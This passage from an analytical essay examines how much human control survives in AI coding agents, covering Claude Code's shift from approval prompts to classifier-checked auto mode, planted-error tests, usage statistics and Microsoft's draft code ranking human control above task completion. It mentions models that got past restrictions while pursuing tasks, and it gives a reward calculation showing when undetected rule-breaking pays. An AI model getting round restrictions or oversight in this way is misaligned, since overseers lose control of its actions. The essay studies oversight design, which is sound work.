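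Coding assistants have developed much as Branwen predicted. An agent that can run its own tests finds mistakes that a program limited to suggesting text would miss, and developers now train models by rewarding them for completing coding tasks. His argument explains the pressure to make tools more autonomous, but it is little help in predicting which human controls will remain. An agent can search files and run tests by itself and still need permission to delete a database. Mammography software has remained a tool for decades, partly because law and liability keep a radiologist in charge.

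Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has tried to revive the non-agentic option. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposed a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could also serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

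Someone can turn a good question-answerer into an agent with a few lines of code. The program repeatedly queries the system for the action that would best achieve a goal, carries out the answer and reports what happened. Bengio's design would prevent this only if whoever controlled the system also controlled how people connected it to other software. The guardrail is easier to defend because its design assumes that agents will exist, and coding companies have since adopted a much simpler version.

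### What happened to the approval prompt

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, initially asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). Users could relax this rule, and many did.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of AI agent autonomy, which CFA UK reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, the figure was above 40 per cent after about 750 sessions, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work, the top one in a thousand, grew from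 under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though the median stretch was still 45 seconds.

Anthropic interpreted the pattern to mean that experienced users stop checking each action and watch for trouble instead. That is plausible, and it would be a reasonable way to supervise. But someone who has turned off the prompts can no longer object by rejecting one, so interruptions might rise even if the person objects less often overall. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of those who start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces the study's caution that some users may have been changing a default they never liked. The study also counted interruptions without establishing whether they prevented mistakes.

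By the summer Anthropic had decided that permission prompts were failing. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of them. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. From 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in "auto mode", in which a separate classifier model checks actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Horvitz's threshold rule weighed acting against asking the user, but when auto mode blocks an action, it usually has the agent look for a safer route. Auto mode goes back to asking for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

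Before changing the default, Anthropic ran a planted-error test, which hospitals and armies could also run on their own reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and replaced one routine prompt in each session with the text of a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

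Anthropic also reported how the two sets of decisions overlapped. The classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, and people had blocked six of those. This implies that requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. On these figures, the old approval step would have added almost no protection beyond the classifier, although it was the main feature that made Claude Code look assistive.

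The testers were not risking their own projects, which may have made them careless, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it says that teams and businesses using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. The article does not report how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, the equivalent of f in the review formula. None of this is likely to account for a gap of 75 percentage points.

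Anthropic's evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, and a model graded the harm. If auto mode sessions are also flagged more often for trivial reasons, their percentage will be lower even if the agent is no safer.

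Other developers have done the same. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes how OpenAI's Codex can pass approvals to a separate reviewing agent. Anthropic staff told the software developer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company used auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, manual approval remains available, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

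To its credit, Anthropic made the comparison for Claude Code before it changed the default there. In October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps too, but its published figures cover only Claude Code. A programmer can usually restore an old version of a file, while someone using an app to send email or fill in forms often can't undo what the app did.

### Plans, judgment calls and the reader's time

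Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, but only 3 per cent of individual actions. A plan says in ordinary language what the agent is trying to do, so a person can judge it. Some rejections must have been about taste or scope rather than danger. Still, a designer who wants people to keep control would do better to ask them to review the plan than to approve a long series of commands.

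An AI agent may shape a decision even when an expert makes it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The analysis involved choices with more than one reasonable answer, and the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Without any influence from the agent, they would have chosen it about half the time, because the two possible assignments were equally likely. The result undermines the common assurance that the agent does the work while the expert makes the decisions. However, the trial does not measure automation bias in the usual sense, because following reasonable advice is not a mistake.

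The time people have limits how much finished work they can review. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' interactive working hours at the company outnumbered employees' by six to one in August 2026. Non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they built tools to monitor the agents. Code review may also become less careful as people use agents for longer. *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code, found that approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points with longer use while written comments fell by 22 per cent, according to the blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). Better code would also earn more approvals, so these figures alone can't establish that reviewers became careless.

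### How Anthropic counts augmentation

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, seems to directly measure whether assistants have stayed assistive. A model sorts a sample of conversations into patterns, two of which count as automation. In the "directive" pattern, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document. In the "feedback loop" pattern, the user returns with corrections or results. Augmentation covers conversations in which the user works on a task with Claude over several rounds, has Claude check the user's own work, or uses Claude to learn.

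Augmentation made up 57 per cent of conversations and automation 43 per cent in the first data, from early 2025, according to a summary of Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues' *Anthropic Economic Index Report* (2026). Anthropic's September 2025 edition classed as automation about half of the use of its Claude.ai website and 77 per cent of the use by businesses that connected their own software to Claude. In the January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026), augmentation was ahead again on the website, by 52 per cent to 45. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly further, both on the website and in use through businesses' own software.

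The latest edition, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), gives a reason to doubt that people kept as much control as those figures suggest. It acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because so much work has moved to agents. Its main text gives no overall split. In mid-November, the index's website still showed Anthropic's last update as 26 June.

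Overall automation can rise without rising in any one product if use shifts toward the more automated products. Suppose 45 per cent of chat sessions and 80 per cent of agent sessions are automated, and neither figure changes. If agent sessions grow from a tenth of all sessions to half, overall automation rises from 48.5 to 62.5 per cent, but a report on chat alone would show no change.

The rule for sorting interactions matters just as much. Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, used the index's data and concluded that 78.7 per cent of interactions were augmentation. They counted feedback loops, 32.5 per cent of the total, as collaboration. Anthropic counts them as automation, which would make the same data 53.8 per cent automation. Either choice is defensible, since a person who asks for a more casual email is giving feedback but may be doing none of the writing.

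Neither version measures safety. A one-line request to translate a menu counts as automation, and a long conversation about whether chest pain needs an ambulance can count as learning. The classifier also can't detect whether the user checked the answer before acting on it.

The June report has a more useful measure of autonomy, which rates how much Claude decides for itself on a five-point scale. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chat and Cowork apps. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For example, the median blog post took 13 rounds of exchange in the apps and one prompt in Claude Code. The gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that used Anthropic's Sonnet models, so more capable models do not fully explain the loss of human involvement. The product's design probably matters, though people may also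 choose Claude Code because they want to delegate.

### Why HCI's alternatives had little effect

Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, ask why HCI researchers had so little effect on how these products developed, despite decades of designing for human control. Drawing on two earlier studies of 24,758 AI patents from roughly a decade, they conclude that most of the inventions are better suited to replacing people than to working with them. The patents clustered around tasks that one person does alone, and few concerned collaborative work.

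They offer four explanations. First, augmentation is hard to do well. Second, patent holders and funded founders are mostly men, which they think has favoured values such as efficiency and control. Third, investors reward quick savings on labour. Fourth, HCI research seldom reaches industry. Patents on AI have cited 13.4 per cent of papers from the main HCI conferences, compared with 25 per cent of those in computer vision.

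The evidence for these explanations is uneven. The claim that augmentation is difficult relies on a study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers of scientists who worked with AI, but MIT said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the study's data. The citation figures are sounder but may understate HCI's influence, because good interface ideas spread without patents. Shneiderman would recognise Claude Code's plans, interruptions and reversible edits, for example. The economic explanation fits the coding agents best. If auto mode really lets teams finish 25 per cent more changes, customers of a company that insisted on manual approval would finish a fifth fewer changes than they could with auto mode.

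Patents also don't show how anyone tested a product. Constantinides and Quercia recommend building safety in from the start, and they offer developers the self-driving car industry as an example. That industry works on automation, which suggests that augmentation may not have the better safety methods.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft, which sold the first Copilot as a partner for programmers, has now tried to write human control into rules for its models. On 14 September 2026 it published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal,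 September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule.

This ranking is much more specific than a promise to "empower" people. A tester could check it by giving a model a task that it can finish only by breaking a restriction, and seeing whether it stops. The ranking also addresses a real problem, since models in the 2026 laboratory incidents got past restrictions while pursuing their assigned tasks.

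Turning the ranking into training is harder than writing it down. Suppose a model earns 1 point for finishing a task and 0 for stopping honestly, and graders detect one in ten of the cases where it finished by breaking a rule. If the penalty for getting caught is L, breaking the rule earns on average:

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × L

Training will favour breaking the rule unless L is greater than 9. Giving half a point for an honest stop lowers that threshold to 4, but could teach the model to give up on difficult tasks. The code's priorities will affect behaviour only if Microsoft gets these rewards right and catches enough violations.

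Microsoft's new code of conduct is still a draft, and the company is seeking feedback on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). According to THE Journal, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code therefore can't yet count as a safety practice, and nobody can yet judge whether it changes what a model does.

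The code's scope is also narrow. Its rules apply to Microsoft's in-house MAI models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The web page for Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* advertises one of these, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, as an agentic model built into GitHub Copilot. But Copilot also offers models from other companies, so a programmer could use its menu to switch to a model that the rules don't cover.

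### What a lasting difference would look like

A company that takes human control seriously should be willing to keep a control that works, even if it slows the product down, and to replace one that doesn't work. Anthropic's test gave it good grounds to replace the approval prompt. Keeping a control that catches mistakes but reduces sales would be a harder test of commitment. Plan approval may be such a control, because people do reject plans, and a company could find out how many of the rejected plans would have caused harm.

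The makers could run the decisive experiment themselves by randomly assigning new users to approve each action, approve only plans, rely on a classifier, or combine plan approval with a classifier. If serious unintended harm occurs in one session in 10,000, they would need about 470,000 sessions in each group to detect a drop by half, according to the formula used for the mammography and car trials. A popular coding agent could supply that many. The researchers would need to count harm to outsiders as well as lost files, and to include users of ordinary apps.

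Outsiders would also need access to the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how well people oversee agents inside AI companies, and includes a plan to give independent evaluators access to internal data. If Microsoft and Anthropic both published results from planted-error tests for several generations of models, readers could compare a company that ranks control above finishing the task with one that has made automatic approval the default. The most informative finding would be that either company had delayed a release because its users had stopped catching mistakes.
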